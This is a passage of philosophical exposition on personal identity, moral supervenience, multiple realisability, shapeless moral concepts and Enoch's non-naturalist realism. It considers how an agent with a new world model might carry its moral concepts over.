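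Parfit replied that he had a closer relation in mind. If we knew the facts about a person's physical and psychological continuity, and understood the concept of a person, we could work out everything there was to know about her survival. He calls such a higher-level fact "merely conceptual" in relation to the facts below it. He says that claiming it matters when those facts do not treats language as more important than reality. Facts about particles are not related to facts about people in this way, because we could know how every particle in a woman's body was moving, and understand all our concepts, and still be unable to work out all the relevant facts about her.

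So he needs only a narrower premise:

(2*) When a fact just consists in others, and is merely conceptual in relation to them, nothing but those others can matter.

Parfit describes an insect or an alien that wriggles after an injury. We might know everything about its behaviour and nervous system and still ask whether it is in great pain or feels nothing. He finds it incredible that this could be a question about words. If he is right, pain is not merely conceptual in relation to nerves, so premise 2* does not apply to it, and the badness of pain can stay at the level of experience however many levels lie below. The C-fibre example is not a counterexample to 2*, because nobody could discover which fibres are involved in pain just by understanding the word "pain".

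It is less clear that the reply protects everything else. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, distinguish questions about conscious experience from the question whether microphysical truths entail ordinary large-scale truths *a priori*, that is, by reasoning alone. Suppose microphysical truths do entail everything *a priori* except truths about experience. Then the existence of a forest would be merely conceptual in relation to its particles, and by 2* it could not matter in itself. That would trouble someone who thinks a forest is worth preserving even if nobody ever sees it, though not someone who thinks only experiences have value. If the entailment held for experience as well, Johnston's objection would again apply in full.

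Parfit could answer that the forest's particles matter together, although no single one does. But a list of their positions looks no more important than a list for the same amount of gravel until someone recognises that it describes a forest. To value the particles because they make up a forest is to argue from above.

The reply also depends on who must be able to "work out" a fact. If the standard is what human beings can calculate, a fact could stop mattering because somebody built a faster computer. That would be odd for a view that Parfit calls realism about importance. If the standard is what a perfect reasoner could calculate, many more facts may be merely conceptual.

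Kowalczyk doubts that even identity is merely conceptual. He argues that the facts about physical and psychological continuity are compatible with there being no persons who last through time, and that we cannot create new things with words, except perhaps in literature or law. The principles that connect continuity with persons may therefore be substantive, even though they involve no souls. If so, someone who cares about identity cares about more than a word. This weakens Parfit's charge against Johnston, but it gives no reason to care about identity. Kowalczyk notes that even if people were immaterial souls, we could ask why it matters whether a later benefit goes to the same soul that bore an earlier burden.

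Johnston later came closer to Parfit on this point. In 2016, as Kowalczyk recounts, he considered things that are just like persons except that they can survive slightly less psychological change. On a reductionist view, Johnston argued, only our use of words like "person" could make the difference between such things and persons. He did not think such a difference could give persons a moral status that the other things lacked. Unlike Parfit, he concluded that something must be wrong with the naturalistic picture of persons.

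### Why supervenience cannot decide between them

According to Merricks (1999), in *Review of Dancy*, Johnston understood "consists in" as "supervenes on". On that reading, reductionism is only the claim that two cases cannot differ in who survives without differing in the lower-level facts. Johnston called the argument from below invalid because something can matter even if the facts on which it supervenes do not matter as such. He was right on that reading, since we cannot infer which things are important from how they vary together. Parfit needs the closer, partly conceptual relation. Sydney Shoemaker, who contributed to the same collection, also insisted that consisting in something must be more than supervening on it. Merricks complains that Parfit's reductionism has so little detail that it hardly counts as a metaphysics of personal identity.

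Moral supervenience does not settle the dispute either. Let L be a complete lower-level description of a case, and let h(L) be the facts about who survives, which both philosophers agree that L fixes. If only identity matters, the value of the case is v(h(L)) for some function v. If only continuity matters, its value is u(L) for some function u that does not depend on identity. Both values are determined by L, so on either view, two cases with the same lower-level facts have the same value.

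The table compares these two simple views, with 1 for an outcome as good as ordinary survival and 0 for one as bad as death. The table follows Parfit's description of the double transplant. Johnston thought identity was indeterminate in such cases, so he need not accept the identity column.

| Operation | Does the patient survive? | Who is psychologically continuous with her? | Value if only identity matters | Value if only continuity matters |
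|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transplant | Yes | One person | 1 | 1 |
| Double transplant | No | Two people | 0 | 1 |
| Both halves destroyed | No | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Supervenience does not rule out either column of values.

According to premise C of the supervenience proposal, a situation has the same value whichever model describes it. A burn seems terrible when we describe it as a pain and neutral when we describe it as moving particles. Replacing a whole brain at once seems like death in the everyday model, and like a change in the order of some surgical steps in the finer one. If C is true, at least one impression in each pair is misleading. Most of us trust the everyday model about the burn, and Parfit trusts the finer model about the surgery, but C gives no reason to prefer one model in either case.

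The choice affects ordinary life as well as imaginary operations. In everyday morality, a man is bound by a promise only if he is the person who made it. Kowalczyk shows how to restate such rules without mentioning identity: the man is bound if he is psychologically connected to or continuous with whoever made the promise. Both people who wake up after a double transplant would then be bound by the patient's earlier promises.

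He considers a similar rule for compensation, on which a later benefit makes up for an earlier burden to the extent that psychological links connect the two. Suppose a man works hard in his twenties to save for a holiday. He can take one month off at 35 or, thanks to compound interest, two months at 45. Around 40, he has repeated episodes of amnesia and changes of character, though not enough to make him a different person. If identity is what matters, the two months compensate him better. On Kowalczyk's restated rule, the single month might compensate him better, because it would go to someone more strongly connected with the young man who earned it. Ngo's egoist, who came to think of identity as a matter of degree, might also choose the single month. Both rules treat any two lives alike if they contain the same lower-level facts, so supervenience does not settle which holiday compensates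 him better.

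## Moral properties with many physical realisations

Kowalczyk's rules about promises and compensation refer to psychological links, such as memories and intentions, instead of personal identity. In humans these links depend on nerve cells, but perhaps they need not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people might one day extend their memories with computer chips. Some human memories would then not be neural. A rule about memory would apply to physical states with very little in common, and a physical restatement of the rule would have to cover them all.

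### The candy machine, pain and cruelty

A property is multiply realizable if different things can have it because of different lower-level properties. For example, a candy machine might charge two coins for a chocolate bar. This table describes everything such a machine does.

| Present state | What comes out when someone inserts a coin | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first coin | Nothing | Waiting for the second coin |
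| Waiting for the second coin | A chocolate bar | Waiting for the first coin |

The table does not specify what the machine is made of. In one machine, waiting for the second coin might consist in a raised lever, and in another, an electric charge. A third machine might have a man inside who remembers that he has already taken one coin. All three are in the same state because each will produce a bar when the next coin arrives.

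Pain is the usual example in philosophy of a property with many physical realisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, many philosophers have held that physical states with no shared physical features can all realise the same pain. If pain were just the firing of C-fibres, no creature without C-fibres could feel it, which Hilary Putnam thought implausible. Field (2010), in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety*, illustrates Putnam's point with aliens whose pain occurs in green slime and cyborgs whose pain occurs in silicon. Functionalists about the mind have an explanation for this variety. As Francescotti describes their view in *The Non-Reductionist's Troubles with Supervenience*, an internal event realises a mental property because it plays the right role, not because of its intrinsic physical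 features. For pain, the role might be that bodily damage tends to cause it and that it tends to cause distress and attempts to escape.

A man can be cruel by kicking a dog, by humiliating a pupil or by never answering his lonely mother's letters. The resulting suffering might also consist in different physical events in different victims. Field similarly says that unprovoked violence, theft, unjustified mockery and deceit can all realise wrongness. He is describing Cornell realism, the view that moral properties are natural but do not reduce to other natural properties. Cornell realists compare moral properties with being an acid, a catalyst or a gene. These properties are all useful in scientific explanations, but none of them obviously reduces to a kind that physicists recognise.

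None of this conflicts with strong supervenience, which allows two acts to be wrong without being alike in their base properties. Not everyone agrees that multiple realisability rules out reduction, and Jaegwon Kim thought it only made reduction messy.

### Functionalist moral realism

A moral realist can treat moral properties as functionalists treat pain. On this view, a moral property is a real property that we pick out by its role, which consists of its connections with other moral properties and with what people do, feel and suffer. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have defended a view of this kind, which we can call functionalist moral realism.

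The definitions use a technique named after Frank Ramsey. First, collect the claims about morality that people accept, or would accept after enough reflection. A tiny collection might contain three: cruel acts cause suffering that the agent enjoys or doesn't mind; most cruel acts are wrong; and people who think an act wrong tend to avoid it. Call the conjunction T(cruel, wrong). Next, replace the moral words with variables, to get T(X, Y). Then define cruelty as follows:

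x is cruel ↔ ∃X ∃Y (T(X, Y) and x has X).

In words, an act is cruel if and only if it has the property that fills the first place in the pattern. The right-hand side contains no moral words, so someone who had never heard "cruel" could use it. The definition works only if one pair of properties fits the pattern much better than any other. A serious attempt would need far more than three claims.

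If cruelty is bad because of its role, then anything that plays that role is bad, whatever it is made of. An agent that learned that some aliens are made of slime would have to find out which events in the slime play the role of suffering. Its old value would then apply to those events, so it would not need a new value for slime. This is another case of composition, with roles as the coarse states and physical mechanisms as the fine ones.

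The method assumes that value belongs to the causal role. This is plausible for a candy machine, since few customers care whether it contains levers or circuits. It is less obvious for pain, as Parfit's wriggling alien suggests. If pain is bad because of how it feels, an event might play pain's whole causal role without being bad. A functionalist has to reply either that nothing could play the whole role without feeling like pain, or that the role matters more than people think.

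It is also unclear which role to use. In the "Moral Twin Earth" thought experiment, people on Earth and Twin Earth use "wrong" in much the same way, to criticise and discourage, but different families of properties guide their use. For example, people on Earth might call acts wrong for reducing happiness, while people on Twin Earth might call them wrong for breaching certain duties. The two communities still seem to disagree when one calls an act wrong and the other doesn't. One realist response is that both families of properties fulfil a common functional role, so the communities are talking about the same subject. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) argues that the problem can recur for this response.

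Even if the response succeeds, it helps a translator only a little. A role broad enough for both families to fulfil can't determine which family makes acts wrong. A narrower role might determine this, but then at least one community would be using "wrong" for something else, and the communities' disagreement would be hard to explain.

### Redescribing the role

So far the role has stayed fixed while the agent learned about new mechanisms. A new world model may also change how the agent describes the role.

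Suppose the owner of the candy machine discovers that some of the coins in circulation are forgeries with the same size and weight as real ones. He used to describe the machine as giving a bar for two coins. He could now say that its role is to take real money, in which case it is malfunctioning, or to take metal discs of a certain kind, in which case it is working properly. Both descriptions fit everything the machine did before the forgeries appeared.

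The role of pain can divide in the same way. In the everyday model, withdrawal caused by damage is one kind of event, but a finer model might distinguish reflexes from learned, planned avoidance. An animal that pulls back from heat but never learns to avoid it would have the role under one description and lack it under the other. The surgeon's patient who was awake but paralysed is a problem for both descriptions, since he did not withdraw. A functionalist can say that he would have withdrawn if his muscles had been working, but then the role includes what would happen in other circumstances, which the new model must also represent.

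So an agent has to translate the role into the new model before it can use the role to carry values over. This may still be progress, because "damage", "escape" and "distress" might be easier to find in the new model than "bad". But if they are themselves everyday terms, each raises the same difficulty as "cruel".

Replacing every word in the definition with a variable, including the non-moral ones, might avoid this, but the definition would then fit too many things. Without the words "coin" and "chocolate", the table for the candy machine describes anything with two states that responds to every second input, such as a gate that opens on every second push. The surgeon faced the same problem when two maps fitted the structure of her models equally well. Some words in the definition of a role therefore have to keep a fixed meaning, and the agent needs those words in its new model.

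### A base property that matches wrongness

A role might be unnecessary if the base facts contained something that all wrong acts share. Strong supervenience seems to provide such a feature. Rosen's argument used a collection of complete base descriptions, one for each possible wrong act. In *Non-Naturalism*, Suikkanen builds a property from a similar collection for right acts, and the same steps work for wrong ones.

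1. Let W be the property of satisfying at least one of these descriptions, that is, being D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or ….

2. Every possible wrong act has W, because its own description is on the list.

3. Suppose that an act which isn't wrong also had W. It would satisfy some description Dₖ, which a wrong act satisfies too. The two acts would be alike in every base respect but would differ in wrongness, and strong supervenience rules this out.

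4. So, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has W.

W covers every input to the base-to-value function whose output includes "wrong". If the function holds only given the actual moral principles, as Rosen thinks, W matches wrongness only in worlds with those principles. Suikkanen adds, citing Timothy Williamson, that global supervenience would not be enough to construct W.

Allan Gibbard built a similar property without starting from moral facts. He imagined someone with a complete plan, who has decided to do A₁ in circumstances C₁, A₂ in C₂, and so on for every situation. The acts she thinks she ought to do are then the ones with the property of being A₁ in C₁, or A₂ in C₂, and so on. A thoroughly selfish planner would produce an equally complete list, so the existence of such a list is no evidence that the acts on it have anything interesting in common.

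### Whether the disjunction is a natural property

If the base is natural, each Dₖ is a combination of natural properties, and an act has W just by satisfying one of these combinations. Suikkanen therefore presumes that W is natural too. Others object that there are no disjunctive properties, or at least no infinitely disjunctive ones. Brad Majors and Graham Oddie have also questioned whether the long predicate picks out a descriptive property, since it might pick out a moral one. Bart Streumer has replied to both objections.

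Part of the dispute concerns what properties are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLaughlin and Bennett explain that if properties are just the meanings of predicates, there are disjunctive and negative properties, because some meaningful predicates are disjunctive or negative. But if properties are universals, which are real features that things share, then being either a haircut or a halibut may not be a property, since fitting that description doesn't make a haircut and a halibut resemble each other.

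Even someone who accepts such combinations may doubt that they belong to the same kind as their parts. Being sedimentary is a geological property. A cat is not sedimentary, but few people would say that it has the geological property of being non-sedimentary. Descartes thought that minds have no spatial extension, but it would be strange to conclude that he attributed to them the physical property of being unextended.

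James Dreier argued that naturalists can explain moral supervenience and non-naturalists can't. In *Dreier on the supervenience argument against robust realism*, Mendonça replies that strong supervenience alone shows only that a moral property has the same instances, in every possible world, as a huge disjunction of natural properties. Getting from there to naturalism takes two further assumptions: that the disjunction is itself natural, and that properties which necessarily have the same instances are identical. (Jackson's argument for the second assumption is discussed with Parfit's account.) Until there is an independent argument that any combination of natural properties is natural, a non-naturalist can reject the first.

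That seems right, but much of the dispute is about how to use the word "natural". The meaning Ridge described, in terms of an ideal empirical science, matters more here. No scientist would look for W, because it explains and predicts nothing that the separate descriptions don't. So even if W counts as natural in some broad sense, an agent can't expect to come across it by improving its physics or biology.

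The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and composition. Someone who tests a hundred pieces of jadeite learns very little about nephrite. Likewise, if wrong acts had nothing in common except being on the same list, a thousand correct verdicts about familiar wrongs would be poor evidence about whether an unfamiliar act is wrong.

### Beth's theorem and finite definitions

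An infinite list might still have a short equivalent. For example, "even" means the same as "2 or 4 or 6 or …". A theorem by the logician Evert Beth might appear to guarantee something similar for wrongness.

Beth's theorem concerns theories in first-order logic, where every sentence is finite and words like "all" and "some" range over things but not over their properties. A *model* of a theory is any structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. Let T be a theory with the word "wrong" and some base words. Humberstone's *Note on Supervenience and Definability* (1998) gives the two notions that the theorem connects.

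*Implicit definability* means that any two models of T that contain the same things, and agree on which of them each base word applies to, also agree on which of them are wrong.

*Explicit definability:* there is one finite formula φ(x), containing only base words, such that T implies ∀x (x is wrong ↔ φ(x)).

The theorem is that if T defines a word implicitly, T also defines that word explicitly. So if a theory allows no variation in wrongness once the base facts are fixed, it implies a finite definition of wrongness in base terms.

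Supervenience resembles implicit definability, but it compares only possible worlds, while Beth's condition covers every model of the theory, including models that correspond to no possible world. The following example shows why this difference matters, and has the same structure as Dewar and colleagues' example about the sentence F.

Suppose that burying some waste is wrong if and only if it ever harms anyone. The base vocabulary has a separate word for each year: H₁ for harming someone in the first year, H₂ for the second, and so on without end. In every possible world, these facts fix whether the burial is wrong. Let T contain every first-order sentence in this vocabulary that is true in all possible worlds. T includes "if H₁, then wrong", "if H₂, then wrong", and so on for every year. It can't include a sentence that lists every way for the burial to be wrong, for the same reason that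 no finite sentence could express F.

For any N, any finite set of sentences from T is consistent with the burial being wrong and harming nobody in years 1 to N, because all of this is true in a possible world where the first harm comes in year N + 1. The compactness theorem of first-order logic then implies that T has a model in which the burial is wrong and harms nobody in any year. This model matches no possible world, but it agrees in every base respect with another model of T, in which the burial harms nobody and isn't wrong. T therefore fails Beth's condition, and no finite definition follows, although wrongness supervenes perfectly.

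A better vocabulary solves the problem in this case. If the agent has a word for years in general, it can say "there is a year in which it harms someone". McLaughlin and Bennett make the related point that the base properties may have to include general ones before any of them entails the supervening property. But a suitable general word may not always exist, and an agent would need some idea of what wrong acts have in common before it could look for one.

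Comparing acts within each model doesn't meet Beth's condition either. A theory might imply only that the wrong acts are either exactly the harmful ones or exactly the deceitful ones. Within any model of this theory, two acts alike in harmfulness and deceitfulness are alike in wrongness. But if act *a* is both harmful and deceitful, *b* is only harmful and *c* is only deceitful, the wrong acts could be *a* and *b*, or *a* and *c*. Humberstone proves that this kind of supervenience is equivalent to "piecewise" definability, which means that the theory implies that one of a finite number of definitions is correct, but need not imply which. His result corresponds to weak supervenience.

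The same issue arises in the physical sciences. In *Physicalism*, Hellman and Thompson (1975) defended a thesis about how physical facts determine other facts, and Humberstone notes that they paid considerable attention to how Beth's theorem bears on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that philosophers often turned to such theses because they wanted a relation weaker than identity or definability. It would therefore be odd if definability followed automatically from them.

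### Whether moral concepts have a shape

People rarely learn words from definitions, so the lack of a finite definition need not stop them from using moral words well. This leaves open what they learn instead.

John McDowell answers, in a passage that Tsu (2012) quotes and discusses in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, that there may be nothing at the base level to learn. However many cruel acts we describe in base terms, those terms may give us no way to group just those acts together. A concept like this is called *shapeless* at the base level. Someone who tried to learn "cruel" purely from base descriptions could memorise the list but not go on to new cases. According to McDowell, competent speakers share a form of life, including a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what is similar to what. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and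 dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers may see filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why anyone called them pious.

Thick concepts, such as cruelty, seem to describe an act and evaluate it at once. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks these concepts can't be separated into a description and an evaluation must also accept that they are shapeless. However, Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that more general factors can explain shapelessness, so it may not be special to evaluation. If that is right, a translator would have similar trouble with many ordinary words.

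Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell and others in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They begin by noting that descriptive information changes moral judgements. If we learn that a woman broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. If we then learn that she did so to save a life, we think she acted rightly. If we later learn that many other people died as a result, we return to our first opinion. Their main argument is that people meet only a finite number of examples of a moral word and yet can apply it to new cases, and that the best explanation is that the examples have something in common that people have recognised. Without such a pattern, they argue, nobody could have learned the word.

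The pattern could be complicated. Wittgenstein thought games have no common feature, only overlapping similarities. One game might share F₁ with a second, which shares F₂ with a third, which shares F₃ with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four games then have the property of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃. This is more than the trivial property of being one of those four games, since a fifth game could have it too.

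They also appeal to what they call a platitude, that predicates apply because of how things are. Someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide has to point to a difference between the two. If cruel acts had no common pattern at the base level, it would be incredible that people applied "cruel" to them so consistently.

Tsu finds none of this decisive. He cites Jay Garfield's objection that people can only learn a pattern if it is fairly short, yet nobody has managed to state one even for "game". People may also learn in other ways. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, subjects took longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one, which suggests that they compared each animal with typical birds instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people learn rules with exceptions. For example, they infer that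 Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, but withdraw the inference when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. People also apply "jade" consistently to two quite different minerals.

These replies weaken the argument less than they seem to. Someone who compares new cases with typical ones is still following a pattern, "similar enough to these". The real disagreement is about how to measure similarity. If we could state the measure in base terms, the concept would have a shape, though an intricate one. McDowell would expect the measure to depend on a sense of what matters, which we could not state in those terms. Neither side has settled this. Tsu is right that Jackson and his colleagues need to say which measure they mean, and they also have more to prove, because they claim that there must be a shape, while McDowell claims only that there need not be one.

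For a moral realist, the argument from learning has a further gap, because it is about which acts competent speakers would *call* cruel. If moral facts are independent of anyone's opinion, a whole community could learn the same pattern and still misjudge a new case.

### A realiser never met before

Suppose explorers find a creature that feeds on light and has no nerves. When they cast a shadow on it, its surface ripples and it drifts away. Some of them follow it and keep shading it because they like the ripples. Are they being cruel?

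If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, speakers have already learned a pattern that may settle this question. A translator could in principle extract the pattern from their judgements, state it in the terms of the new model and apply it to the creature. But if the disjuncts they have learned all describe animals with nerves, the creature may fall under none of them. The speakers might also have learned any of several patterns that classify every familiar animal the same way.

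Someone who judges cruelty by comparison with prototypes would hesitate, because shading a nerveless creature is very different from kicking a dog. A default rule, such as that tormenting a living thing for fun is cruel, would let her answer at once, provided that she counts the shading as torment. She would withdraw the verdict if she learned that the ripples were only a kind of digestion. But to do that she must know which discoveries ought to change her mind, and a strange enough creature might have features that no rule covers.

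On McDowell's view, no base description of the creature would answer the question for someone without the right sensibility. The explorers would have to understand what light means to the creature, and whether losing it is like hunger or like a cloud passing over. They might be able to, since people have extended their sympathy to unfamiliar animals before. But an agent that gave up its everyday concepts and kept only the physical description could no longer do this. If moral concepts are shapeless, then, an agent has a strong reason to keep its old concepts.

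### Why an endless condition is not a principle

Moral philosophers have usually hoped to use principles to extend their judgements. *Moral particularists* deny that morality depends on principles, and they often argue by counterexample, such as that killing is wrong but may not be in self-defence. A defender of principles can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes, that the correct principle was always "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Each time the particularist finds another exception, the defender adds it to the principle, which gets longer.

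Strong supervenience guarantees that some version of the principle has no counterexamples. As a last resort, the defender can put W in the condition: "an act is wrong if it is D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …". Hardly anyone on either side counts this as a victory for principles. Margaret Little and Jonathan Dancy, both particularists, argued that such a condition isn't a moral principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement with them. The condition is a huge disjunction, includes much irrelevant information, and doesn't explain why any of the acts is wrong. Even philosophers who use supervenience to argue for principles accept that they need further premises, such as the one about learning.

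The encyclopedia says that a principle can serve as a *standard*, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a *guide*, which helps people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but it is useless as advice, and "have a diversified portfolio" would help an investor more. The endless condition would be true of every wrong act, but it could not serve as a guide, because no one could read it. It would also fail as a standard, because even someone who could read it would not learn what was wrong with any of those acts.

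Richard Holton has suggested a position between the two camps, on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, an agent could understand every case it had met and still need a new principle for the next one.

A short principle would be much more useful to the explorers. "It is wrong to make a creature suffer for fun" applies to what they are doing if the creature suffers, and to the same treatment of any other creature that suffers. The endless condition also covers the shading, if the shading is wrong, but the relevant entry describes one shading on one afternoon, down to the position of Jupiter. If the explorers shade the creature again a minute later, Jupiter will have moved, and they will need a different entry.

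## Enoch's account: supervenience explained by moral principles

Moral principles help people judge new cases, and they may also explain why moral facts supervene on other facts, which non-naturalists find hard to explain. David Enoch, a prominent non-naturalist, explains supervenience partly by moral principles and partly by moral concepts.

### Robust realism and the brute necessity challenge

*Taking Morality Seriously* (Enoch 2011) defends *robust realism*, the view that there are "objective, irreducibly normative truths" (quoted in Sepielli's review of the book). One of Enoch's arguments is that we may believe in normative truths because deliberation needs them, much as we may believe in electrons because science needs them. Someone deciding whether to leave her job, for example, has to assume that there is an answer worth finding.

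His other main argument is that denying that morality is objective has unacceptable moral implications. Two friends who disagree about whether to play tennis or see a film should probably compromise. If moral disagreements were also mere clashes of preference, someone who objects to cruelty would have the same reason to compromise with someone who enjoys it.

The view remains controversial. Faraci (2012), in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, reports that Hartry Field ranks the book highly on its back cover among "texts arguing for an obviously false conclusion".

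Many non-naturalists share the intuition, which Enoch labelled "just too different", that natural and normative properties are too unlike each other for one to be a kind of the other. McPherson argues that this difference creates a problem for their view. His argument, the brute necessity challenge, has three premises.

(1) Two possible worlds that are alike in all base respects cannot differ morally.

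(2) Non-naturalists have to accept this as a brute necessary connection between discontinuous properties.

(3) Accepting a brute necessary connection between discontinuous properties counts significantly against a view.

A connection is brute if nothing explains it. Moral properties are discontinuous with natural ones if they are *sui generis*, as non-naturalists believe. Naturalists escape the challenge because they reject the discontinuity. If badness just is a certain natural property, nobody needs to explain why the two always occur together.

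Premise 3 is a cautious version of Hume's dictum, the claim that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. McPherson's version counts only brute (unexplained) connections against a view, and the view's other merits might outweigh them. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, gives an example of a harmless connection. Necessarily, every brick is identical to itself. Being a brick and being self-identical are very different properties, but the connection between them isn't mysterious, because everything is identical to itself.

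Some philosophers would accept the drawback of leaving supervenience unexplained. Zangwill (1997), in *Explaining Supervenience*, defended the view that some supervenience relations are brute and need no explanation. Enoch tries to explain moral supervenience.

### Specific and general supervenience

Enoch distinguishes two claims. *Specific supervenience* is the supervenience of moral properties on the particular natural properties that the true moral theory names. If utilitarianism is true, for example, the wrongness of acts supervenes on their failing to maximise happiness. *General supervenience* is the claim that moral properties supervene on some natural properties or other. (The gods who torment each other are a problem for a natural base, but the distinction works equally well with a wider one.)

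People can accept general supervenience without knowing which specific claim is true. For example, someone may not know whether lies are wrong because they cause harm or because they betray trust, but still be sure that two lies alike in every natural respect are either both wrong or both permissible.

Enoch explains specific supervenience by the content of the basic moral norms. We can set out the explanation in four steps, again assuming utilitarianism.

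1. It is a basic norm that acts are wrong if and only if they fail to maximise happiness.

2. This norm holds in every possible world.

3. Take any two possible acts that both maximise happiness, or both fail to. The norm gives the same verdict on each.

4. So acts cannot differ in wrongness unless they differ in whether they maximise happiness.

Parking rules work similarly. If a regulation mentions only the street and the time of day, that explains why two cars parked on the same street at the same time are either both legal or both illegal. The main difference is that a council can change its regulations, while step 2 requires the basic moral norms to hold in every world. If they hold only with Rosen's normative necessity, the argument covers only worlds that share our norms.

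Enoch does not explain general supervenience in this way, because he thinks it would hold "regardless of the true first order theory". A Kantian and a utilitarian accept different norms, but both accept general supervenience. Enoch says instead that it is a conceptual truth. Like Hare, he argues that someone who kept violating it would seem to be using moral words in a non-standard way. He takes this to be a basic feature of moral concepts, with no further explanation, and says that at this point "metaphysics has by and large been left behind".

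According to Rocheleau-Houle (2018), in *Non-Naturalism and the Metaphysics of Normative Properties*, Enoch also regards the specific and general claims as logically independent. This is doubtful in one direction, because a complete set of specific claims implies the general one. For example, if every moral difference requires a difference in happiness, and happiness is natural, then every moral difference requires a natural difference. But the specific claims don't imply that the general claim is a conceptual truth, or that it would have held under another moral theory, and Enoch wants a separate explanation for these features.

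Enoch compares theories by how many "plausibility points" they gain and lose. He accepts that robust realism loses some but argues, according to Faraci, that the loss is relatively insignificant. This is a reasonable way to answer McPherson, since premise 3 of McPherson's argument makes such a comparison relevant, but the result depends on how well Enoch's two explanations work.

### Whether concepts can explain the connection

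McPherson thinks conceptual explanations do not work for non-naturalists. He imagines adding the word "kat" to English, stipulating that it refers to cats and that, by definition, all kats wear hats. If this stipulation succeeded, it would follow that cats wear hats, which is absurd.

We could more modestly stipulate that nothing counts as a kat unless it wears a hat. That is legitimate, but there may then be no kats. Similarly, our concept of a moral property may imply that nothing counts as one unless it supervenes. This would not explain why any irreducible property meets the condition. If none does, there are no moral properties, and robust realism is false.

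Rocheleau-Houle objects that Enoch's explanation only restates what it should explain. He borrows an example from James Dreier, who asks how the facts underlying St Francis's goodness necessitate it. It does not answer his question to say that goodness is a moral property, and that by definition some underlying fact necessitates it. Väyrynen makes the same point using magnets. Even if attracting iron were part of the concept of a magnet, physicists would still have to find out how magnets do it.

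Väyrynen also reports Dreier's objection that Enoch explains the wrong necessity. Moral concepts may guarantee the outer necessity, that each moral property a thing has is necessitated by some base property. But the challenge concerns the inner necessity, which might be, for example, that whatever is painful must be bad, and concepts alone do not guarantee that.

Enoch has a partial answer, because the basic norms explain the inner necessities. For example, if "pain is bad" is a necessary norm, painful things have to be bad. But we can still ask why that norm is necessary rather than some other. Väyrynen thinks explanations of this kind leave too many significant normative truths unexplained.

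Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau extend the conceptual strategy to the inner necessities. They argue that some substantive moral claims, which they call "moral fixed points", are conceptual truths. One example is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to humiliate people simply for pleasure. They say that a system of rules without these claims would not be a moral system. Rocheleau-Houle replies that this, too, only restates the connection.

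Even if they are right, the fixed points would be of limited use for value translation. The fixed points apply to "beings like us in a world such as ours", which means, among other things, mortal beings with bodies who can feel pleasure and pain. An agent with a new world model may not know which things in it are beings like us.

### What principles would have to be like

Elliott (2014), in *Can Moral Principles Explain Supervenience?*, finds Enoch's explanation incomplete because it lacks an account of what moral principles and moral properties are and how they are related. He develops one by comparing moral principles with laws of nature. Stephen Mumford has posed a dilemma about such laws. If they are external to the things they govern, it is hard to see how they make those things behave as they do. If they are internal, for example because attracting other bodies is part of what mass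 is, they only describe how things behave and don't govern them.

The same difficulty arises for "pain is bad". If badness and the principle are distinct, we need to explain why badness always occurs where the principle requires it. Elliott concludes that moral properties must depend on the principles for their existence, and suggests that they are relations between principles and natural properties. A pain would be bad because it stands in a certain relation to a principle about pain, much as a car is illegally parked only in relation to a regulation. Badness would then not be an independent property that could vary by itself.

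This would explain a great deal, but it may get the explanation backwards. It is natural to think that the principle is true because agony is bad, rather than that agony is bad because of how it relates to a principle.

Many moral theories have several principles, which can conflict. Nancy Cartwright raised a problem about conflicting forces in physics. If two forces pull a body in different directions, it moves in a third, and she doubted that the separate forces were real. Elliott argues that moral reasons avoid this problem in a way that forces cannot. They might do so because an outweighed reason still counts for something. If a woman breaks a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to help an accident victim, she should still ring to apologise.

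Selim Berker raises a different problem: moral principles already seem to contain claims about what makes acts right or wrong. Suppose the principle is that promising to do something makes it something you ought to do. Then the promise seems enough to explain why you ought to do it, and the principle adds nothing. Enoch (2019), in *How Principles Ground*, answers by distinguishing normative from metaphysical grounding. One way to apply the distinction is to say that the promise alone is the moral reason you ought to act, but a metaphysical account of why the promise has this significance must also mention the principle.

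### Bhogal's objection

In *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*, Bhogal examines a related strategy that, unlike Enoch's, doesn't appeal to concepts. Its most influential defender is T. M. Scanlon. On this view, every moral fact is either a general principle or a particular fact, such as that this lie is wrong. The principles are necessary, so they never vary. Together with the natural facts, they settle the particular moral facts, which therefore vary only when the natural facts do. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg call this strategy "divide and conquer" and think that if it works, the attention philosophers have given to strong supervenience "looks rather misplaced".

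Bhogal asks which feature of the moral principles explains supervenience, and argues that it cannot be their particular content. He uses Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg, one inch wide, that will not go into a round hole one inch across in a board. Listing every particle in the peg and every force on it could explain the failure, but most of those details make no difference, because the peg would still not fit if its particles were arranged slightly differently. The better explanation mentions only that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg's corners stick out too far. Similarly, if utilitarianism had been false and Kantianism true, moral facts would still have supervened on natural ones, so the truth of utilitarianism does not explain why they do. Bhogal thinks Enoch was making much the same point when he gave general supervenience a separate explanation.

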